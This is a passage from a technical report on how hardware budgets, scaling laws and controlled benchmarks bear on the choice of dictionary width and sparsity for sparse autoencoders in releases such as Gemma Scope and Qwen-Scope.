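The expansion factor falls by a factor of 8.4 from the smallest model to the largest. The larger model probably also represents more features. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error when the number of active latents was held constant. A dictionary of 16,384 latents is therefore likely to describe Gemma 3 27B more coarsely than Gemma 3 270M, even though the two dictionaries have the same label in the release. Someone comparing the two models using these dictionaries could mistake a difference in coverage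 for a difference between the models.

The Qwen team instead scaled the dictionary with the model. Their dense models, which use every parameter for every token, have activations of 2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers, and the dictionaries are 16 times as wide. They don't explain why they chose 16.

The team departs from its usual rule for two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. These models have 30 and 35 billion parameters, but their activations are only 2,048 numbers long, the same as in the 1.7B model, so the rule gives them the same 32K dictionary. The team therefore also trained dictionaries 64 times as wide as the activations, to capture finer-grained features. This reason concerns quality rather than hardware, and it suggests that the team doubted whether activation length alone was a good guide to width. The wider dictionaries have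 an L0 of 100 and the narrower ones 50, so users comparing them cannot tell whether width or L0 causes a difference.

A fixed memory limit would produce neither rule. A developer who always filled the available memory would use narrower dictionaries for larger models, because each latent takes more memory when the model's activation vectors are longer. By the earlier formula, the weights, gradients and running averages for a million latents take 168 GiB for Gemma 3 27B and 20 GiB for Gemma 3 270M. Hardware that can train the dictionary for the 27B model could hold nearly nine million latents for the 270M model. If memory limited the widths in Gemma Scope 2, it did so only for the largest models, and the developers then used the same widths for the others.

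In Qwen-Scope, the memory a dictionary needs grows with the square of the activation length, but even the largest dictionary for a dense model needs only 12.5 GiB, which fits easily on one modern GPU. The team trained SAEs at all 64 layers of that model and at two values of L0, so a limited budget may still have influenced the settings.

Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-27B allow a more direct comparison because they are the same size and have activations of similar length. At every layer, the Gemma model has dictionaries of 16,384 and 262,144 latents. The Qwen model has dictionaries of 81,920, which is five times the smaller Gemma width and about a third of the larger. Both companies are well equipped and worked with similar model dimensions, so those dimensions clearly didn't determine the width. The companies may have had different budgets for the work, or just different conventions.

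The dictionary sizes suggest whether each group chose a width or an expansion factor. The widths in both Gemma collections are powers of two, while the expansion factors are untidy. The Qwen team's width of 81,920 isn't a power of two, but it is exactly 16 times 5,120, so they evidently chose the factor first. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, both quantities are powers of two, but He, Shu and colleagues name their dictionaries by expansion factor. Powers of two are convenient for hardware because they divide evenly among chips. That can explain why a developer picks 16,384 over 17,000, but not why they pick it over 262,144, which is also a power of two.

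### Which layers get the widest dictionaries

The trade-off between width and coverage is clearest in Gemma Scope. Lieberum and colleagues wanted SAEs at every layer because circuit analysis, which traces a computation through the model, needs them. They trained only a few dictionaries with a million latents, all on the residual stream, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For Gemma 2 27B, they trained SAEs of only one width, 131,072 latents, at three similarly spaced layers.

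If the computation for an SAE is proportional to its width times its training tokens, and each width comes in equally many sparsity levels, the three widest dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B take about ten times as much computation as all 78 of the narrowest. Under the same assumptions, training a million latents at all 78 sites would take roughly 12 times as much as everything the group trained on that model. The group doesn't say why it stopped at three layers, but its budget seems the best explanation. A preference for particular layers could also explain the choice, but the three layers are evenly spaced, as a developer without such a preference would choose.

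McDougall and colleagues expanded the coverage considerably. Every layer of every Gemma 3 model has a dictionary of 262,144 latents, 16 times as wide as the narrowest ones in both releases. The million-latent dictionaries again cover only the residual stream at a few layers, this time the four at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

The release includes cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for the 270M and 1B models, which fits the same pattern. The developers start their multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer SAEs to save time. The parameter counts suggest that CLTs for the larger models would have needed too much compute, though the developers don't say so directly. With the same total number of latents, a CLT for the 4B model has nearly three times as many parameters as one for the 1B model, and a CLT for the 27B model has 26 times as many as one for the 270M model.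 For all five models, the release includes a substitute that needs less compute, a crosscoder, which describes four layers with one shared dictionary. Researchers who want to use these CLTs to follow a computation through every layer have to study a small model.

The number of SAEs in Qwen3-Instruct SAE falls even more sharply as the models grow. He, Wang and colleagues trained 336 SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, covering every combination of two widths and two L0 values at three sites in each of its 28 layers. They trained 108 on Qwen3-4B, with one width and one L0 at each site, and nine on Qwen3-8B, on the residual stream at layers 0 to 8. They call large SAE collections computationally expensive and plan to add the remaining layers later.

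Unlike Lieberum and colleagues, who spread their incomplete set over the depth of the model, they released SAEs for only the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B, a quarter of the model, probably because they trained the layers in order and had got that far. In their main experiment, they made the smaller models refuse requests by strengthening one latent, at layer 18 of Qwen3-1.7B and layer 19 of Qwen3-4B. That experiment leaves out Qwen3-8B, for which they had no SAE at a comparable depth. Among the seven releases, this is the clearest case of unfinished training limiting what the developers themselves could study.

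The group trained its SAEs for Qwen3-8B on 9 billion tokens, which was all that remained of a public 10-billion-token sample of educational web text after a tenth was set aside for evaluation. One could easily mistake this total for a hardware limit, but it may only reflect the size of a convenient dataset.

### Settings that people copy

Both Gemma collections use a batch size of 4,096 for every width and model. If memory had set the batch size for each dictionary, the narrow ones would have larger batches, because the table of pre-activations for 16,384 latents is 1/64 the size of the table for a million. Perhaps the widest dictionaries limited the batch size and the developers used it for the rest to make comparisons easier. It is at least as likely that 4,096 was the usual number. McDougall and colleagues write that they largely kept the earlier training method, and they describe in detail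 only what they changed.

A batch size of 4,096 is just as common in software guides. *Training SAEs*, a tutorial for the library SAELens, uses it for a one-layer model with 21 million parameters. The same batch size is used for Gemma 3 27B, which is more than a thousand times larger. An example in Decode Research's *Extending SAELens* combines 4,096 with an expansion factor of 8. OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, a guide from the group behind Llama Scope, also uses batches of 4,096 activations. None of these examples includes a reason for the number. It may not be the libraries' default, but newcomers often start from a working example and change only what they need to.

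Developers can copy settings that were themselves copied. The post *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, about one-layer models, follows Anthropic's training details with a few listed exceptions, including a batch size of 4,096. Nous Research has published a SAELens template for AI agents, which sets an expansion factor of 8, a batch size of 4,096 and layer 8 of GPT-2 small. An agent that follows the template will reproduce all three values, whether or not they suit its question.

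Developers may reuse the same batch size because it divides evenly among chips, keeps new results comparable with old ones, or saves them a search. Only the first reason involves hardware, and it is a matter of convenience. To show that a hardware limit set the batch size, a developer would have to report which larger values they tried and why those failed. None of the seven groups reports this.

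He, Wang and colleagues changed the batch size to 20,480 without giving a reason. They used 14 GPUs, and 20,480 is not divisible by 14, so they can't have chosen that size to split each batch equally among the GPUs.

He, Wang and colleagues stayed close to Gemma Scope for other settings. They adopted JumpReLU largely because it had worked well there, and they use the same bandwidth, 0.001, which sets the width of the window for JumpReLU's approximate gradient. Lieberum and colleagues had chosen this value for quality, after comparing several at multiple layers and sites. But they made that comparison on activations rescaled to a standard size, and He, Wang and colleagues don't mention rescaling in their account of training. A well-tested value can therefore lose its justification when someone copies it, even if hardware plays no part.

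Some papers state that they kept a library's settings. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that make a model reason step by step. They trained SAEs for two small Qwen3 models with the sparsify library, used its defaults unless they specified otherwise, and tuned only the choice of layers for each model. They report a batch size of 16, which in sparsify counts passages of text. If each passage had 1,024 tokens, a batch would contain 16,384 activations, so batch sizes from different libraries aren't directly comparable. They set 192 active latents per token, well above the values in most of the released collections, and don't explain why.

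Reported settings can also be wrong. He, Xiong and colleagues report a width of 26,624 latents for the Qwen3-4B dictionary, but they also use latent number 66,391. The expansion factor of 32 that they report for the smaller model would give 81,920 latents, enough to include it. Anyone inferring hardware limits from the published width would think the dictionary was about a third as wide as it probably was.

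For the other models in its study, the group downloaded existing SAEs, including those from Gemma Scope 2, and so adopted all their settings. It steered Gemma 3 4B at layer 29 and Gemma 3 12B at layer 31, strengthening chosen latents to change what the model does. Each is one of the four layers in its model for which McDougall and colleagues trained extra SAE variants. If one layer were picked at random from the later half of each model, both would have extra variants only about one time in 45. The group says it selected the layers on validation data, but it may have considered only the layers with extra variants, which Gemma Scope 2's developers recommend for steering. If a limited budget is why only four layers per model have extra variants, that budget also influenced which layers a different group, with its own hardware, searched for reasoning.

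## Fitted scaling laws for dictionary size and sparsity

The released settings show what dictionary sizes developers chose, and scaling laws can estimate how much they would have gained from a larger one. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts error from the resources used. For SAEs, the error is usually the fraction of variance unexplained, and the resources are computation, dictionary size and L0. Most of these formulas are power laws, in which each doubling of a resource cuts the error by the same percentage. If doubling the dictionary size cuts the error by 10%, doubling it again cuts the remaining error by another 10%.

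Later studies build on the scaling laws that Gao and colleagues fitted to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 small and a series of models up to GPT-4.

### How training time grows with width

The group fitted one law to the lowest error achievable with a given amount of computation. This error falls toward a floor of 0.09, and a tenfold increase in computation removes about 18% of the error above the floor. A separate law gives the error at convergence, when more training no longer helps.

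Wider dictionaries needed more tokens to converge, with the number growing roughly as $M^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $M^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. These exponents are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the group tried only widely spaced learning rates. The computation per token also grows in proportion to $M$, so the total for GPT-4 grows as about $M^{1.65}$. At that rate, doubling the width takes about three times as much computation, and a dictionary 128 times as wide takes about 3,000 times as much.

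By this rule, the widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope probably had too little training. They have 64 times as many latents as the narrowest ones, so they would need 12 to 15 times as many tokens to converge equally well, but they were trained on only four times as many. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the narrow dictionaries may have trained for longer than necessary and the exponent may differ for Gemma 2. Still, a developer can keep a dictionary at its intended width and save compute by training it on fewer tokens.

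The rule must also fail at some width. With L0 fixed at $k$, the average latent fires on $k/M$ of the tokens. If the width grows 128-fold and the training data only 23-fold, the average latent fires less than a fifth as many times during training. Gao and colleagues point out that the training signal per latent would eventually shrink to nothing, so very wide dictionaries should need more data than the rule predicts.

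### The joint law

For GPT-4, the group also fitted the error at convergence as a function of width and sparsity together:

$$E(M,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26\ln k \,-\, 0.017\ln M \,-\, 0.042\ln k\,\ln M} \;+\; e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085\ln k}$$

Extra width reduces only the first term. The other term is a floor that depends on $k$ alone.

With 131,072 latents and 32 active per token, $\ln M$ = 11.78 and $\ln k$ = 3.47. The first exponent is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, which gives 0.220. The floor's exponent is −1.320 − 0.295 = −1.615, which gives 0.199. The total error is 0.419, so this SAE would explain about 58% of the variance. The table repeats the calculation for 128 times as many latents and for four times as many active ones. Its last column combines the convergence rule with the earlier operation counts for sparse kernels, assuming that the number of tokens needed does not depend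 on $k$.

| Latents | $k$ | Error above the floor | Floor | Total error | Computation to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 16,777,216 | 32 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.30 | About 3,000 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.34 | 1.003 |
| 16,777,216 | 128 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.23 | About 3,000 |

Increasing the width removes a larger share of the error above the floor when L0 is higher, and vice versa. Doubling the width removes 11% of that error at $k$ = 32 and 14% at $k$ = 128.

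Gao and colleagues expected the error to keep falling toward zero, since a sufficiently large SAE can reconstruct anything, but the formula fitted substantially worse without a floor. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of them close to noise. To see how noise behaves, they trained SAEs on random vectors with 768 entries, the same length as GPT-2 small's activations. Doubling the width removed less than 3% of the error, compared with about 16% on the real activations. The apparent floor may therefore be error that falls very slowly. With 16 million latents and $k$ = 32, this error makes up two thirds of the total error, and no realistic increase in hardware would remove much of it.

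The law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the length of the activation, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that length. The rows for 16 million latents are also extrapolations, because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train their SAE of that size to convergence. The hardware limit therefore also kept them from testing the law where a test would have been most informative. At smaller widths, the law's predictions are fairly close to an independent measurement. For three successive doublings from about 16,000 latents at $k$ = 32, the GPT-4 law predicts gains in explained variance of 3.3, 2.9 and 2.6 percentage points, while Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, measured 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 on Llama-3.1-8B.

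### Which way a hardware limit would push L0

If a developer can train at most 131,072 latents but wants a lower error, raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduces the error from 0.42 to 0.34. Reaching 0.34 with $k$ still at 32 would take about 2.4 million latents, nearly 19 times as many, and around 125 times as much computation. The higher $k$ adds about 0.3% to the operation count. Even if it eliminated all the savings from sparse kernels, computation would rise at most sixfold.

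A limit on width therefore gives developers who want low error a strong reason to raise L0, which outweighs the mild reason to keep it low to save compute in sparse decoding. Their dictionaries would have fewer latents in total but use more of them per token than dictionaries built to reach the same error with unlimited hardware.

It is unclear whether any developers have responded to a limit in this way. Those who set L0 by convention, or to keep descriptions short, would accept the higher error. None of the seven groups behind the large releases mentions cost as a reason for its L0. The Qwen team gave its wider dictionaries the higher L0, the opposite of what we would expect if it had been compensating for a lack of width.

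### How Anthropic divided its budget

Templeton and colleagues used scaling laws to decide how to split a fixed budget between latents and training steps. The method comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where researchers trained SAEs on a four-layer transformer with many combinations of width and steps. With the batch size and other settings fixed, they looked for the combination with the lowest training loss at each budget. This loss is the squared error plus five times the sum of the firing strengths, so its values aren't comparable with those of the joint law.

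For Claude 3 Sonnet, the best number of latents and the best number of steps both grew approximately as power laws of the compute budget, with latents growing somewhat faster. Because the budget is the product of the two, ten times the compute would call for more than 3.2 times as many latents and less than 3.2 times as many steps. Gao and colleagues' convergence rule implies a similar division, with 4.0 times the latents and 2.5 times the tokens. Templeton and colleagues warn that the trend may change at larger budgets.

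A developer who follows this procedure fully gets both the dictionary width and the training time from the budget. With more hardware, the procedure would recommend a wider dictionary, even if the questions about the model stayed the same. Hardware drives these choices in the sense that they divide a budget between them, and the developers say so openly.

How a compute budget is divided between the number of latents and training time may affect the latents more than the loss. Anthropic's researchers mention cases in which training half as many latents for twice as long, which takes the same computation, changed the squared error and the sparsity penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Comparing losses can therefore fail to distinguish between two divisions of a budget that produce noticeably different descriptions of each token. With this type of penalty, L0 can also shift without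 anyone having decided to change it.

### Reconstruction is not the goal

The main objection to choosing settings this way is that a compute-optimal fit minimizes the compute needed to reach low error, while researchers want latents they can interpret. Gao and colleagues called the approach "arguably unprincipled" and added that a wider SAE can reconstruct more easily because its choice of latents carries more information. Choosing 32 latents out of 131,072 can convey about 426 bits, and choosing 32 out of 16.8 million about 650. Some of the fall in error from 0.42 to 0.30 might come from this added information, whether or not the new latents match anything in the model.

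*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that partly frozen SAEs can match normal ones on reconstruction and come close to them on interpretability scores. Strong reconstruction may therefore not be enough to show that an SAE has found the true features.

Anthropic's researchers had similar reservations about their own method. They called the loss a "useful proxy" because dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents and fewer dead ones. But they added that the link between loss and usefulness is imperfect and "may break down at sufficient scale", and they recommended continuing to inspect the latents. Their work on training methods in the same period explicitly aimed to lower the loss, and they were generally pleased with any change that consistently reduced it by 1%.

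A procedure that considers only the loss can choose a plan that leaves most of the dictionary's latents dead, as long as the remaining latents lower the loss enough. For example, most latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were dead. The division of the budget was not the only cause, since Gao and colleagues used different training techniques and had only 7% dead latents among 16 million.

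Training every SAE to convergence avoids part of the objection by removing differences in training time, but the wider SAE still has the looser constraint. It also takes far more computation. Gao and colleagues suggest that the ideal lies between the two approaches. The developer must still judge how much extra training the latents are worth, because these laws don't determine that.

### When new latents find no new features

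Extra latents might also lower the error by describing features that the dictionary already covers. Some concepts vary continuously, and a model may represent their values along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. The days of the week, for example, lie around a loop. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask whether an SAE would use its latents on such shapes instead of on rarer concepts.

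The toy dictionary from the start of this report shows why adding latents might lower the loss without capturing a new feature. Its four latents point along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). To rebuild the point (0.71, 0.71) on a circle around the origin, two of them must fire, with a combined strength of 1.41. A fifth latent pointing at that point could rebuild it alone with a strength of 1, which lowers the sparsity penalty even though the circle is still the same feature. When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling as they added latents that each covered a shorter arc, and it leveled off only after dozens of latents.

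Their model of a full dictionary treats training as a problem of allocation. Feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of tokens and receives $m_i$ latents, which leave a loss $L_i(m_i)$ each time it occurs. The best allocation minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(m_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i m_i = M.$$

If every feature is a single direction, each needs only one latent, and a dictionary of $M$ latents finds the $M$ most common features, so a wider dictionary always finds more features. If some features are manifolds, the result depends on two rates. The paper assumes that features become rarer as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is a feature's rank by frequency, and that the loss on each manifold falls as $m^{-\beta}$, where $m$ is the number of latents assigned to it.

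For example, suppose a circular feature occurs on 10% of tokens, with $\beta$ = 0.05, and already has 1,000 latents. Adding one more reduces the average loss by about $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 1000^{-1.05}$, or 3.5 millionths. Giving that latent to a new feature that occurs once in a million tokens would reduce the loss by only one millionth. Adding latents to the circular feature remains the better use of them until it has about 3,300.

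If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $M$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide finds five times as many features. Even a single manifold can severely reduce the number of features found. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold and $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

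More computation allows a wider dictionary, which the scaling laws predict will have a lower error. If most of the new latents subdivide familiar features, a hardware limit on width would reduce coverage only slightly. But if each latent represents a distinct feature, the same limit would exclude the rarest concepts.

Michaud and colleagues do not settle which case applies. They measured how quickly firing rates decline from the most to the least active latents in some Gemma Scope SAEs and found slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, which they take to imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. By their own definition, however, the slope should equal $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and therefore outside the model's range. The measurement therefore gives little support to either case. A more speculative estimate, based on the scaling laws of language models themselves, is that $\alpha$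 lies between 0.07 and 0.34.

The value of $\beta$ depends on the manifold's shape. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions it was roughly 0.05, low enough to cause trouble with any of these positive values of $\alpha$. But when the strength of the feature also varied, so that the points filled a thick shell, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. The paper describes this geometry as more realistic, and it is probably the strongest argument against the worry. The paper's search of a Gemma 2 2B layer also found few latents crowded together in nearly the same direction, as extensive subdivision would produce.

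Later evidence from a language model lies between the two cases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct concepts such as colors, temperatures and years. The reconstructions kept improving well past the number of dimensions each concept occupies. For years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade. So real SAEs do use surplus latents on curved features. But the pessimistic case requires the surplus to keep growing as dictionaries become much wider, and these SAEs had expansion factors of only 8 and 16.

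### The law at other layers

Curvature may also explain why width helps more at some layers than at others. The joint law describes one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted a version of it separately to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. At $k$ = 50, the exponent on width is 0.181 in the GPT-4 law. In both Gemma models it was within about 0.03 of that value at the same relative depth, but lower in the middle layers and at the end. A developer who applied the GPT-4 law to a middle layer would overestimate the benefit of a wider dictionary.

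In the 9B model, a measure of the activations' curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. To separate curvature from other differences, Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds. A manifold's number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as SAE width increased, while its curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width trained.

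The Gemma results have a weakness that stems from hardware limits. Most layers of the 9B model have only two dictionary sizes, a factor of eight apart, and the wider dictionary had twice as much training data when Gao and colleagues' rule calls for about 3.5 to 3.9 times as much. Undertraining may therefore explain some of the apparently small benefit of a wider dictionary. It could also distort some layers more than others, since early layers of GPT-2 small took noticeably more tokens to converge. The experiments on artificial manifolds avoid this problem because every SAE was trained to the same convergence criterion.

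## Controlled tests of dictionary size against interpretive quality

A developer who cared only about reconstruction should use as many latents as the hardware allows, but interpretation may require a different number. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the ideal dictionary as having one latent per concept and one concept per latent. A dictionary with too few latents has to leave concepts out or mix several in one latent, while in one with too many, some latents die or duplicate others. This argument implies that there is a best width, and that a hardware limit does harm only if it is below that width. Nobody can count a model's concepts, so researchers have to look for the best width by experiment.

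### How narrow and wide dictionaries fail

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reproduced the typical fault of narrow dictionaries using two orthogonal artificial features of strength 1. The first was active on 25% of inputs, and the second on 5%, always together with the first, as "New York" would be with "US city". The SAE had only one latent. If that latent pointed exactly at "US city", the average squared error would be 0.05, all of it from "New York". Tilting the latent toward "New York", until its "New York" component is about a quarter as large as its "US city" component, lowers the error to 0.038. The trained SAE learned roughly this mixture, which is called hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one.

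Two latents can represent both features, but the sparsity penalty now causes absorption. If both latents fire on New York, their strengths add up to 2. If the New York latent instead points halfway between the two features, it can rebuild the activation alone with a strength of 1.41. The "US city" latent then does not fire on New York, so anyone using it to detect American cities will miss New York.

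Larger dictionaries also split latents into more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, that became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Each fits its own tokens more closely than the general latent did, but a researcher who wants to find or remove base64 as a whole has to find all three.

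To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it on another 250 million tokens. They then measured how far the old latents had moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with those in a copy that had the same extra training but no new latents. Old latents that contained no part of the new features should have moved little. On Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, and it never reached zero. A very low L0 also seemed to increase mixing, but much less than a small width did. The group lacked the compute to test wider dictionaries, so the width at which hedging would disappear, if there is one, remains unknown.

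### Probes, token patterns and ablations

Gao and colleagues varied the width of TopK SAEs and the number of active latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and scored the SAEs on three measures besides reconstruction.

They first looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer in each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing a language or a sentiment. Next they described latents by short token patterns with wildcards, and measured how many of a latent's firings the pattern predicted and how many of those predictions were right. Finally they switched latents off one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread across the model's predictions for the following tokens. The effects were equivalent to changing 10% to 14% of the possible outputs, compared with 60% for switching off one entry of the residual stream.

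The probe, ablation and token-pattern scores all generally improved with dictionary width. More active latents improved the probes and narrowed the ablation effects, but made the token patterns fit worse. These trends no longer held at 512 active latents, close to the activation's 768 dimensions.

The first two scores may favor wide dictionaries for reasons that have little to do with quality. A wider dictionary offers more candidates in the search for the best latent. The probes also read each latent's value before TopK, so a latent can score well on tokens where it never fires. Token patterns fit specific latents more easily than general ones, so splitting general latents into specific ones could by itself raise the token-pattern score. Gao and colleagues call their probe measure "quite noisy", and they could hardly see a trend when they computed automated explanation scores for 400 random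 latents per SAE.

A fourth test is harder to satisfy by splitting latents. The group replaced each latent's true value with the value its token pattern predicted, decoded the result and ran the rest of GPT-2 on it. GPT-2 predicted text better with wider and sparser dictionaries. This test scores the whole dictionary, including the parts that the patterns fail to describe. But the patterns are so simple that the test provides little evidence about latents for abstract concepts.

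### SAEBench, measure by measure

Karvonen and colleagues trained seven types of SAE at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens, in the same order and with a batch size of 2,048. The main width comparison averages over L0 values from 40 to 200. They also scored Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to one million latents, at three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

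| Measure | Question it asks | Effect of more latents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Does the model still predict text well from the reconstruction? | Generally better, up to a million latents |
| Automated explanation | Does a written description predict when a latent fires? | Generally better, up to a million latents |
| Absorption | Does the latent for a first letter miss some words? | Worse, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs |
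| Spurious correlation removal | Does deleting a few latents remove an unwanted concept? | Worse in most designs and in Gemma Scope; better in Matryoshka SAEs |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does deleting one concept's latents spare the others? | Worse in Gemma Scope |
| Sparse probing | Can one latent classify a known concept? | Little difference |
| Unlearning | Does suppressing latents remove dangerous biology knowledge? | Depends mainly on the layer |

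An eighth measure, RAVEL, tests whether an edit can make the model say that Paris is in Japan while it still says that the language spoken there is French. On this measure, the group reports a trend toward better scores at higher L0.

Spurious correlation removal shows why a wide dictionary can be harder to use. In one example, a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses learns gender along with profession. The researchers delete the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and check how much better the classifier then tells professors from nurses in a balanced sample. If a wide dictionary spreads gender over hundreds of latents, deleting 20 leaves most of it in place. Because 20 latents are a smaller share of a wider dictionary, the researchers repeated the test with 5 to 500 deletions, and most designs still did worse at 65,000 latents than at 16,000. ReLU SAEs were an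 exception, but they started from the lowest scores.

Matryoshka SAEs, the other exception, consist of nested dictionaries. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must each larger group that contains them, up to the full width. General concepts therefore keep their own latents no matter how many specific ones the developer adds. But the smallest groups are very narrow SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues found that they hedge more. They reduced this hedging by giving each group about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, and the resulting SAEs did better than both the standard and the plain Matryoshka designs on several SAEBench scores. Part of the apparent penalty for width thus comes from the training objective. With a better objective, developers would have more reason to want a wide dictionary, and they would lose more from a hardware limit.

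Undertraining puts wide SAEs at a disadvantage when all SAEs get the same number of tokens, but it probably isn't the main cause of the decline. The 16,000-latent SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues tracked reached most of their final scores within the first 50 million tokens. The Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 8 to 32 times as much data as those in SAEBench, with more for the widest, and they show the same decline in absorption and concept-removal scores.

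A bigger concern is that the tests use common, general concepts, such as first letters, professions and product categories, which a wide dictionary is likely to split. They don't count the rare concepts that only a wide dictionary contains.

### Well-explained latents that miss cases

Explanation scores rise with width while absorption gets worse. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) helps explain how both can happen. Researchers usually interpret a latent from texts on which it fires, and these may share an obvious theme even if the latent ignores many other texts on that theme. Tian, Tian and Hu gave a language model 15 texts on which a latent fires and had it write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

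Average sensitivity fell as width grew, both in the seven SAEBench designs and in Gemma Scope dictionaries of 65,000 to a million latents. In a million-latent dictionary, 1,347 of the latents tested had explanation scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, so a high explanation score did not guarantee high sensitivity. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to trigger a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures.

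Tian and colleagues excluded from the comparison latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 texts or that stopped firing when the text was shortened. This removed 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million, so the result for the widest dictionaries describes only about a fifth of their latents.

### Removing fictional authors

In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, the effect of dictionary size on unlearning depended on the model. The researchers taught four models facts about invented authors. They then trained ReLU SAEs at every layer, found the latents that responded more to one author than to the others, and suppressed the top 50 to 500. They measured selectivity, which is the increase in loss on questions about that author divided by the increase on questions about the others. A selectivity of 1 means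 that loss increased equally on both.

| Latents | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

In GPT-2 Large, most of the gain came in one jump between 8K and 16K. The gain in GPT-2 Medium is doubtful, because its selectivity fell from 2.5 to 2.4 when the researchers calculated it from medians. The gains in the two largest models remained under the same calculation.

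The study offers a plausible mechanism. In the larger models, wider dictionaries had fewer latents that responded to both the author to be forgotten and the other authors. The overlap among all live latents fell from 0.94 to 0.33 in Llama and from 0.90 to 0.80 in GPT-2 Large, but stayed at about 0.96 in GPT-2 Small. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because in Llama nearly all of the drop came by 16K and selectivity kept rising at larger sizes.

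In the GPT-2 experiments, the sparsity penalty weight was inversely proportional to width, so it was one-sixteenth as large at 64K as at 4K, although the study describes the sparsity settings as the same for all widths. The study gives no L0 values to show how sparse the SAEs were. The higher selectivity in GPT-2 Large may therefore come from more latents, a weaker sparsity penalty, or both. Llama is a better test because its penalty weight stayed fixed, but the penalty applies to the mean firing strength, so its effect on each latent may have weakened as the number of latents grew.

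A higher ratio also doesn't guarantee less damage. In Llama, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 3.0 on the retained authors with 4K latents and by 23.8 with 64K. The 64K dictionary was more selective, but the intervention was also much stronger, so it would be fairer to compare widths at equal damage to the retained authors.

### No width gives a final set of units

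If *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* is right, even a perfectly controlled comparison could find a best width only for a particular task. The paper examines whether some dictionary size yields a complete set of concepts that cannot be divided further. Its main evidence comes from eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. All had the same training data and penalty weight, and their L0 values stayed between 35 and 44, so width was almost the only difference.

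The researchers "stitched" these SAEs together by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. If adding a latent lowers the smaller SAE's error, the latent carries information that was missing. If it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had that information, so the latent has to replace its counterpart to avoid duplication. Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the researchers sorted latents by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller SAE.

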